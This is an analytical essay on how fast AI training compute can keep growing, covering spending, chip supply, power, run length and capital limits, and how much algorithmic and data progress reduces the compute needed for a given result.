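Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, compute grew about 1,600-fold, while spending grew 250-fold and FLOP per dollar grew 6.5-fold. On a log scale, spending again accounts for 75% of the growth in compute.

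Spending accounts for a smaller share of compute growth when the calculation uses older cost data. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4× a year since 2016. Compute has grown about 4.2× a year since 2018, which puts spending's share at 61%. Number formats also affect the result. Epoch AI counts every training operation equally, whatever its precision, but its price-performance measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and does twice as many operations, training compute doubles while measured price-performance stays the same. Part of the 76% attributed to spending would then be a gain that came from the chips.

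Epoch AI has also divided the growth since 2018 by physical cause. The speed of each chip rose 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69× and the length of training runs 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth, more chips for 40% and longer runs for 33%. Faster chips also cost more, so part of their 27% reflects higher spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the largest systems have more than 100,000 AI chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city.

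### Why the trend is not a continuation of Moore's law

Chip performance per dollar has grown by 1.49× a year, close to the 1.41× a year implied by Moore's 1975 forecast of a doubling every two years. If training budgets had stayed constant, this would have multiplied training compute by about 7 in five years. Training compute has instead grown by 5× a year, which multiplies it by 3,125 in five years. That faster growth depends mostly on investment, so the long record of engineering progress behind Moore's law is not a good reason to expect it to continue.

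Nordhaus's series covers more than a century, including several changes of technology, and gives good reason to expect that computation will keep getting cheaper. By contrast, training budgets have grown rapidly for only about ten years, and a handful of companies account for most of that growth. Those companies could cut their budgets within a year if revenue fell short of their expectations or investors lost confidence.

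Spending on compute has kept growing so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. These sums cover running models for customers as well as training them, so they don't directly show how fast training budgets are growing. If training budgets stopped growing, training compute could still rise with chip performance, but it would take about 21 months to double instead of five.

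## How long the growth in computing power can last

Part of the 5× annual growth in training compute has come from longer runs and from labs taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. But very long runs waste money, and that share can't exceed 100%. Once both reach their limits, growth depends on how fast the world adds chips, which takes money, electricity, factories and data centres.

### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

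Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. A longer run gets more computation from the same chips, but a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Beyond a certain length, a training run produces a worse model than a shorter run started later.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out where that point lies. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline T, and the useful computation that a dollar of chips performs each month grows at a continuous rate g. A run of length L must start at T − L, so its total computation is proportional to:

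L × e^(g(T − L))

Slightly extending a training run of length L adds computation at a relative rate of 1/L, while starting slightly later allows the run to use chips and methods that improve at a rate of g. The total is highest when the two rates are equal, at L = 1/g.

Epoch AI later estimated that hardware price-performance improves 1.35× a year and software 3×. The natural logarithms of these rates add up to 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. The table shows the choice for a developer whose deadline is 18 months away.

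| Wait before starting | Length of run | Useful computation per month | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18 months | 1.00 | 18.0 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 2.01 | 24.1 |
| 9.4 months | 8.6 months | 2.99 | 25.7 |
| 15 months | 3 months | 5.75 | 17.2 |

If Epoch AI's trend continues, the longest training runs will reach 8.6 months in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 in the 5× yearly growth of training compute, so if runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, that growth will fall to 5/1.4, or about 3.6× a year.

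The date is uncertain partly because companies don't choose the length of a training run this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the model with past runs. Their lengths were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's upper limits, but the data did not support its account of how researchers decide. In a comment on the post, an Epoch AI researcher defended the model as an upper bound but accepted that other considerations matter. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 72 days in 2024. If run lengths grew from there by 1.4× a year, they would not reach 8.6 months until 2028.

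### The labs' share of the world's AI chips

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would provide the same speed. For the end of 2025, the median estimates in its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) add up to about 6.1 million across five leading labs: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide, assuming new chips take three months to install. By these estimates, the five labs used about 38% of the total, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18%.

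OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, so its share of the stock grew by a third. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that start with a combined 20% of the stock and quadruple their computing power each year while the stock triples. Their share rises to 36% after two years and 63% after four, and in the sixth year they would need more than the entire stock. If all five labs grew that fast from a combined 38%, they would reach that limit in the fourth year, 2029.

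Once the labs' share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock. That stock is all the chips sold so far, minus those retired. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, recent chips soon make up most of the stock, so the stock also ends up growing about 2.5× a year. The stock tripled last year, which still reflected the faster growth in sales during 2023.

A lab can delay the slowdown in its largest training runs by taking chips from its other work. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that such shifts could keep training compute growing 5× a year for another one to two years. But they are becoming more expensive, because demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster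 than the capacity to serve it, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May.

Labs can also rent computing power from each other. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of another. Deals like this raise one lab's growth but don't change the five labs' total computing power.

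### Capital

Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, so even 2.5× annual growth in computing power requires spending to grow by 2.5/1.49, or about 1.7× (70%) a year. Capital expenditure (capex), the money companies invest in buildings and equipment, has grown at almost exactly that rate at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their cash flow from operations has grown only about 23% a year, according to Epoch AI's analysis of company filings, reported in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

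Capital spending at the largest cloud companies began to exceed their operating cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The companies are still very profitable, but they increasingly need outside funding to keep expanding. If their spending grew only as fast as their cash flow, the computing power they bought would grow 1.23 × 1.49, or about 1.8× a year.

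Large technology companies have not slowed their capital spending so far. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion of it at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

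Capital spending on AI of $1 trillion a year is almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it grew 70% a year from that level in 2026, it would reach $8.4 trillion in 2030. If the leading labs could no longer increase their share and still wanted their computing power to grow 4× a year, world spending would have to grow about 2.7× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the whole economy dramatically. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success.

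Lenders have been surprisingly willing to finance computing power. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing it. About $34.5 billion of this debt pays for Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers much of the loss on $30 billion of the chip debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without this protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

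Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2027, especially since Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May. The evidence is weaker for 2029, because Broadcom and Google guarantee the debt with profits that partly depend on demand for AI. A fall in that demand would hurt the borrower and the guarantors at the same time.

### Power, chips and construction

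In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030. The last column below adds the years in which training runs would reach each range if their compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4 (5 × 10^26 FLOP, July 2025).

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Reached at 5× a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 2027–2029 |
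| Power across many American sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 2027–2030 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2028–2031 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 2028–2033 |
| Delays between computing steps | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 2030–2033 |

Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short first, then chips. These limits assume the supply of power and chips expected by then, so a shortage could come sooner.

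The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, whose training needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the capacity for this one run would cost $300 billion.

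As of the last good data, training compute was growing at about the 4× a year that Epoch AI assumed in 2024. At that rate, GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would grow to about 5 × 10^26 by July 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. Power has kept up too. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a site would reach 6 gigawatts in early 2029.

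The supply of chips has grown faster than the projection needed. Epoch AI expected that developers could devote about 100 million H100-equivalents to a single run by 2030. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total keeps growing 2.5× a year, it will pass 100 million in late 2027. In 2024, Epoch AI named two weak points in production: advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports that memory was still in short supply in May 2026 and that three companies make most of it. A new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build.

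Construction may slow the largest runs before electricity or chips do. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If it spent 8.6 months on one run at 30% of its peak 16-bit speed, it would perform:

1.5 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 2.26 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 10^28 FLOP

That is close to what the 5× trend requires in mid-2027. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* forecasts that a much larger site won't exist until the second half of that year. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A run started then would reach about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP by September 2028, but the trend requires 8.6 × 10^28, over three times as much. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double the speed, but the run would still fall short of the trend.

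A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so companies have already settled most of what will be available in 2028. Epoch AI argues that these delays lengthen as projects grow:

| Investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
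| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Investors who want to see returns before funding each tenfold increase in compute must wait longer each time. If a tenfold increase takes two years, compute grows 3.2× a year, and if it takes three, compute grows 2.2× a year. Epoch AI guessed that longer lead times would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. But lead times can shrink. For example, xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days. Investors also seem less cautious than the argument implies. The argument was based on extrapolating growth of 2.2× a year in OpenAI's compute spending, but OpenAI then planned to triple its spending in 2026.

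### What a slowdown would mean over four years

Each limit lowers the growth rate by a different amount, and the differences compound. Over four years, training compute grows 625-fold (5^4) at 5× a year but about 39-fold (2.5^4) at 2.5× a year, a 16-fold difference.

| What happens | Growth per year | After 4 years | Time to reach 625× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The trend continues | 5× | 625× | 4 years |
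| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 163× | 5.1 years |
| Training compute follows chip sales | 2.5× | 39× | 7 years |
| Spending follows cash flow | 1.8× | 11× | 10.6 years |

Even the serious slowdown in the third row leaves a lot of growth. If the largest run of November 2026 used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, as the trend suggests, growth of 2.5× a year would take it to 1.6 × 10^29 in November 2030, close to what Epoch AI thought feasible for 2030. Continuing at 5× a year would take it to 2.5 × 10^30, above even the top of Epoch AI's range for what the electricity supply would allow.

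Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects investment, data, hardware and energy to keep growing exponentially until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a departure from this trend are a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI that automates research. The May 2026 newsletter on the labs' share of compute, however, expects compute growth at the leading labs to slow within a few years unless the economy changes fundamentally. It sees no reason for progress to stop abruptly, since the stock of chips would keep growing even if spending stayed flat.

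Labs have three ways to respond. First, they can spread a run across several sites, as Google probably did for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI expects the links between data centres to be a smaller obstacle than power. Spreading runs would close the gap left by Hyperion, but it wouldn't add any chips to the world's supply. Second, labs can buy more chips to replace the growth that used to come from longer runs, but they would then reach the limits on capital and on their share of the world's chips sooner. Third, they can rely on better software to reduce the compute they need. If software improvements now cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, they would have to cut it to a sixth to make up for compute growing 2.5× a year instead of 5×.

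### Where a slowdown would appear first

If growth in computing power were about to slow, spending plans would probably change first, because companies order chips and sites long before they train on them. The four largest spenders publish forecasts every quarter, and their combined plans for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then slipped to $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its figure because suppliers were late, which points to a shortage of capacity rather than of demand. Capital spending can rise even while computing power stalls if memory and other parts become more expensive.

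Data centre construction is a relatively clear early sign of how fast computing power will grow. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 86 AI data centre sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. If work began on fewer large sites in 2027, less new capacity would open in about 2029.

A slowdown would show up next in chip sales. Epoch AI's sales data hint at slower growth, but they cover a period before NVIDIA had recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips. If growth stays below 2.5× a year once Rubin sales are included, a lull between chip generations will no longer explain it. Estimates of training compute would show a slowdown last. Companies have stopped publishing the figures, so Grok 4 was still the largest training run on Epoch AI's list 16 months after its release.

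## How much less computation the same result now needs

If growth in computing power slows, AI progress will depend more on software. Forecasters often assume that better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given result by about 3× a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected the published estimates in February 2026 and found that they ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including error bars. Researchers also disagree about whether the savings would continue if compute stopped growing.

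### Compute-equivalent gain

Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain formally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If the old method reaches some level of performance with C FLOP, the gain is the function f(C) for which the new method reaches the same level with:

C / f(C)

For example, suppose an old method reaches a loss of 2.5 with 10^22 FLOP, and a new one reaches the same loss with 2 × 10^21. Then f(10^22) is 5. With only 10^20 FLOP the old method reaches a loss of 3.1, and the new one needs 5 × 10^19 to match it, so f(10^20) is 2. The new method is five times as efficient for a large developer but only twice as efficient for a small one.

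Most estimates give a single number, which assumes the gain f is the same at every scale. On a graph of loss against compute, a constant gain moves the curve sideways, while a gain that grows with scale makes it steeper. If the compute needed halves every m months, the annual gain is 2^(12/m).

### Matching an old image classifier

Hernandez and Brown made the most direct measurement. They trained later image classifiers from scratch until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the landmark system of 2012, and counted the FLOP. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed therefore halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency rose about 1.7× a year. The newer networks needed fewer passes through the training images and, in many cases, fewer FLOP per image.

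The 44× gain depends partly on how long AlexNet's creators happened to train it. If they had stopped after 62 passes through the images, the measured gain would have been 30×.

The choice of target matters even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found halving times of 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, close to AlexNet's, 5.4 months for 84%, and 0.67 months for 88%, near the best that any system had achieved. The last figure would mean a gain of almost 250,000× a year. Older methods may level off before they reach a demanding target, in which case no amount of compute would be enough for them and the measured gain has no upper limit.

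### A scaling law that includes the date

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues avoided a fixed target by fitting one formula to many language models at once. They started with Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and let each parameter and each token of data become more useful every year:

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

Here Y is the model's publication date, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which software makes parameters and data more effective. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls at the rate a + b and halves every (ln 2)/(a + b) years. If a were 0.3 and b were 0.7, it would halve every 0.69 years, or 8.3 months.

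Ho and colleagues gathered over 400 models dating from 2012 to 2023, drawn from about 200 papers and their own tests. Of these, 231 had all the necessary data. Their best estimate was that the computation needed for the same result halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.7× reduction a year, which people usually round to 3×. Based on updated data, Epoch AI now gives a much wider interval of 1.5× to 64× a year.

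The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The chosen version explained about 91% of the variation. Versions in which the exponents α and β differed or changed over time did almost as well, at 88–91%. The team could therefore tell little from the data about whether software had moved the curve sideways or made it steeper, although the two have very different implications if compute grows more slowly in the future.

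### Whitfill's objection

The formula also assumes that everyone who trains a model in a given year has equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that Anthropic could not then have better methods than xAI, or xAI better methods than universities. Random differences in software would distort the estimate little, but companies decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

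Suppose one company has excellent methods and uses a modest amount of data, while another makes up for weaker methods with an enormous amount, so that their models end up with similar losses. Anyone who ignores the difference in methods will conclude that extra data hardly helps, and will attribute too much of the improvement over the years to software. If the companies with the best methods also have the most data, they will instead attribute too little to software.

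Whitfill simulated two cases in which the true rate of progress was 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when companies with better methods tended to use less data (a correlation of −0.5), and 16.5% when they tended to use more (+0.5). The size of these errors depends on how much companies' methods vary, which Whitfill had to guess.

To judge how large the real error might be, he compared two estimates of β, which measures how much extra data helps. Controlled experiments that keep the methods fixed give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The rate of software progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so a β nine times too small would make the estimated growth rate nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, 3× a year would become 3^(1/9), or 1.13×.

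The ninefold figure is probably too harsh. Whitfill calls it a first pass. Ho and colleagues also fitted most of their formulas without E, the loss that training cannot remove. Leaving E out makes loss seem to fall more slowly with scale, which lowers β for reasons unrelated to how companies choose their data. It also lowers the estimated yearly improvement, and the team found that including E made little difference to the halving time. The objection is still a reason to doubt any estimate based only on the models that companies chose to train.

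Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, partly avoided the problem by first measuring the benefit of compute alone. They used 38 sets of test questions to place models on a single scale of ability. They then compared larger and smaller models within three families, each trained by Meta with the same methods and data. Ability rose by 0.168 points each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by 1. Software added 0.297 points a year to the best models, equivalent to using e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×, as much compute. But the three families gave central estimates of 4×, 5× and 20×, with error bars from 1× to 50×, and the method assumes that software helps equally at every scale.

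### Removing the innovations one at a time

Ho and colleagues' estimate of software progress implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000× from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the innovations that would account for it. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version (an approach called ablation), and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

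| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer of the network | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | Under 1.05× |

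Even these modest gains overlap. The results of undoing four improvements separately implied a combined efficiency loss of 3.55×, but when the team undid all four together, the loss was only 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine would do worse there than in the car it was designed for, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The team then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading language model design before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer can refer back to every earlier token directly. With all the tested improvements included, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at this scale. For three things it could not easily test, the team used published estimates of the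 gains: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, all these gains come to about 76×, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with scale

To look for the rest, the team trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, the largest with 20 to 30 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each:

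loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The exponent α, which measures how fast loss falls with compute, was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Most of the increase therefore came from the switch to transformers, and the smaller innovations since 2017 added little.

Setting the two losses equal gives the ratio of the compute an LSTM needs to the compute C a transformer needs for the same result. This ratio is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. An advantage of 7.9× at around 10^15 FLOP grows to about 47× at 10^17, with no change to either design.

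The gain from Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data also grows with scale, because Kaplan and colleagues' advice leads developers further from the best balance as they use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from the published scaling laws instead of running new experiments. Their formula gives about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and 46× at 10^25.

The November 2026 version of the paper gives the following breakdown for a model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget it uses for 2023. The shares are on a logarithmic scale.

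| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching from LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

This gain works out to about 2.1× a year and is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× total. The team suggests that better data, errors in their exponents or many small innovations could explain the difference.

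The total depends on a long extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, five orders of magnitude less than a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. An LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match a transformer trained with that budget, so the estimate extends the LSTM curve eight orders of magnitude beyond the data.

Small errors in the slopes could therefore change the total greatly. If the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller and the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×. The annual rate is less sensitive, ranging from 1.8× to 2.6×. The paper's earlier abstract, for the 2026 ICML conference, gave a total of 6,930×, about twice the current one, but an annual rate of only 2.2×.

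LSTMs may also scale better than these experiments suggest, because researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers but few have tried to find the best settings for large LSTMs. I think the finding that transformers gain more from scale is much more secure than the figure of 352×.

### What would happen if compute stopped growing

If compute grows 4× a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of 4^0.39, or about 1.7, each year without any new invention. A researcher who measures progress against LSTMs will therefore report rapid software progress even if developers are only buying more chips.

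An annual rate of software progress means little unless the researcher names the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency gain from these models grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary transformers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses two simple equations to show what is at stake. The usual model multiplies software quality A by training compute T:

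capability = A × T

In an extreme version of scale dependence, software helps only as far as there is compute to exploit it:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T stays at 100 while A rises from 50 to 100 and then to 200. In the usual model, capability rises from 5,000 to 10,000 and then to 20,000. In the second model, it stops rising at 10,000. Data from a period when compute was growing quickly may not show which model is more accurate.

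Some innovations do help at a fixed scale, so the real situation is less extreme. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, software may have become only about 20 times as efficient over the period, less than the 32× Moore's law would give in ten years. Small developers have gained much less from better methods than one would expect from the industry's headline rates.

Limits on compute may also make new methods harder to find, as Erdil argues. In Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past innovations and concluded that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

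James Tillman accepts most of this in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, but he thinks it could either lower or raise forecasts of software progress. Past progress at a fixed scale was slower than people thought, which suggests slower progress if compute stops growing. But if each new scale makes different innovations worthwhile, past progress is a poor guide to how many remain at today's much larger scale. Tillman also cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts designs kept growing with compute, to 7× at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20× at 10^20 in the other. If either is right, the 2× that Gundlach and colleagues allowed is too low, and even more of the progress depends on scale.

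### Better data

Researchers often call these gains "algorithmic progress", but much of the improvement may come from data. Ho thinks AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the best case for this. Developers used to train models on web pages that nobody had sorted carefully. Now they filter the pages heavily, add text written by other models, and choose material that teaches the tasks they want models to perform. Ho adds that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

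This would explain efficiency gains that changes in model design cannot. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software became 10× as efficient each year, it should have become about a million times as efficient in that time, yet the two models' designs are not very different.

Training a model on other models' output can also make the gain look larger than it is. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute. That is a gain of more than 30×, but only because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT. The saving is real for anyone who already has the large model, but it doesn't help a developer build a model better than any that exist.

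In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They couldn't compare losses fairly across datasets, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Over the six years, better data had the same effect as using 12× as much compute, while better designs had the same effect as using 3.7× as much.

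Multiplying these gives 44×, but changing both together was worth only about 15×, or 1.57× a year. As in the ablations, the gains overlapped.

These results are strong evidence that data matters for small models, but weaker evidence that it matters for large ones. A small model has little capacity, so developers must choose its training text carefully. A large one can learn from both good and bad text, and strict filtering may leave too little text to train it on. Tillman cites a study that found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The scores also favour data that resembles the test questions. However, the results may understate the gains from better data, because Patel and Han didn't test text written by experts or by other models, which may be where leading companies have gained most.

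GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly divides this 600-fold saving into four factors: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from making better use of the chips and 8× from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year. The breakdown is a guess, but the total cost is another useful check on much larger claims about small models.

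### Ho's estimate of 10× a year

Despite these doubts, Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that better software cuts the compute needed for a given ability by about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The compute needed would then halve every 3.6 months, with a range from about 2 months to a year.

This estimate is higher than most of those above partly because it covers all stages of training. Ho and a colleague had earlier estimated that reinforcement learning for reasoning models brought an initial gain of roughly 10×, measured on science and mathematics tests. Studies of pretraining alone exclude this gain. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before his estimate without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

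| Estimate | Result held fixed | Gain per year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | Image-recognition accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on text at the scale of leading models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.8× to 2.6× if the exponent gap is 25% off |
| Patel and Han | Easy test questions at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
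| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Ability across 38 sets of tests | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho's best guess | Ability after all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges measure different kinds of uncertainty, so a range isn't more trustworthy just because it is narrower. For example, Patel and Han's range covers random variation between training runs at one small scale, while Ho's tries to cover every possible source of error.

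Comparisons between individual models give noisy evidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge with about the same training compute, which implies a gain of 2–5× a year. But GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. Ho discards such results and describes the evidence overall as "pretty shoddy".

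I find the claim that software becomes several times more efficient each year more credible than the figure of 10×. The larger estimates mostly come from tests that developers try to do well on, so part of the gain may not carry over to other work.

### What AI companies measure

Leading companies can measure their own progress much better than outsiders can, but they rarely explain how they do it. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that improvements in methods and efficiency were worth about 4× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that such figures may count some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, the larger system runs at only 40%, and engineers get it back to 60%. The company might count this as a 1.5× gain from software, but an estimate of compute growth that assumes the chips always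 run at 60% already includes that gain.

Davidson thinks scale dependence inflates such figures only slightly because of how he believes companies calculate them. In one hypothetical example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The company uses the 2025 scaling curve to calculate that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. It reports a gain of 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or 3.3×.

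To see what would happen with fixed compute, the company should instead train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5×. The difference is small because the company compares its methods with those of a year earlier, not with LSTMs.

In the models he uses, AI can keep accelerating its own development without more hardware only if r is above 1, where r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs.

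He argues convincingly that the error is small, but even a small error could matter. Going from 3.3× to 2.5× lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, so an r that seemed to be 1.2 would really be 0.9, below the threshold. The outcome is similarly close in Karthik Tadepalli's model, from GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), where a software-driven intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other factor.

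### An experiment that would settle the rate

To avoid biased data, Whitfill proposes assigning methods and compute at random or by design, so that the best methods don't systematically go with the largest or smallest budgets. Patel and Han's experiment already does this at a small scale. A decisive version would take the best methods and the best datasets from each of five years and train all 25 combinations at each of 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP.

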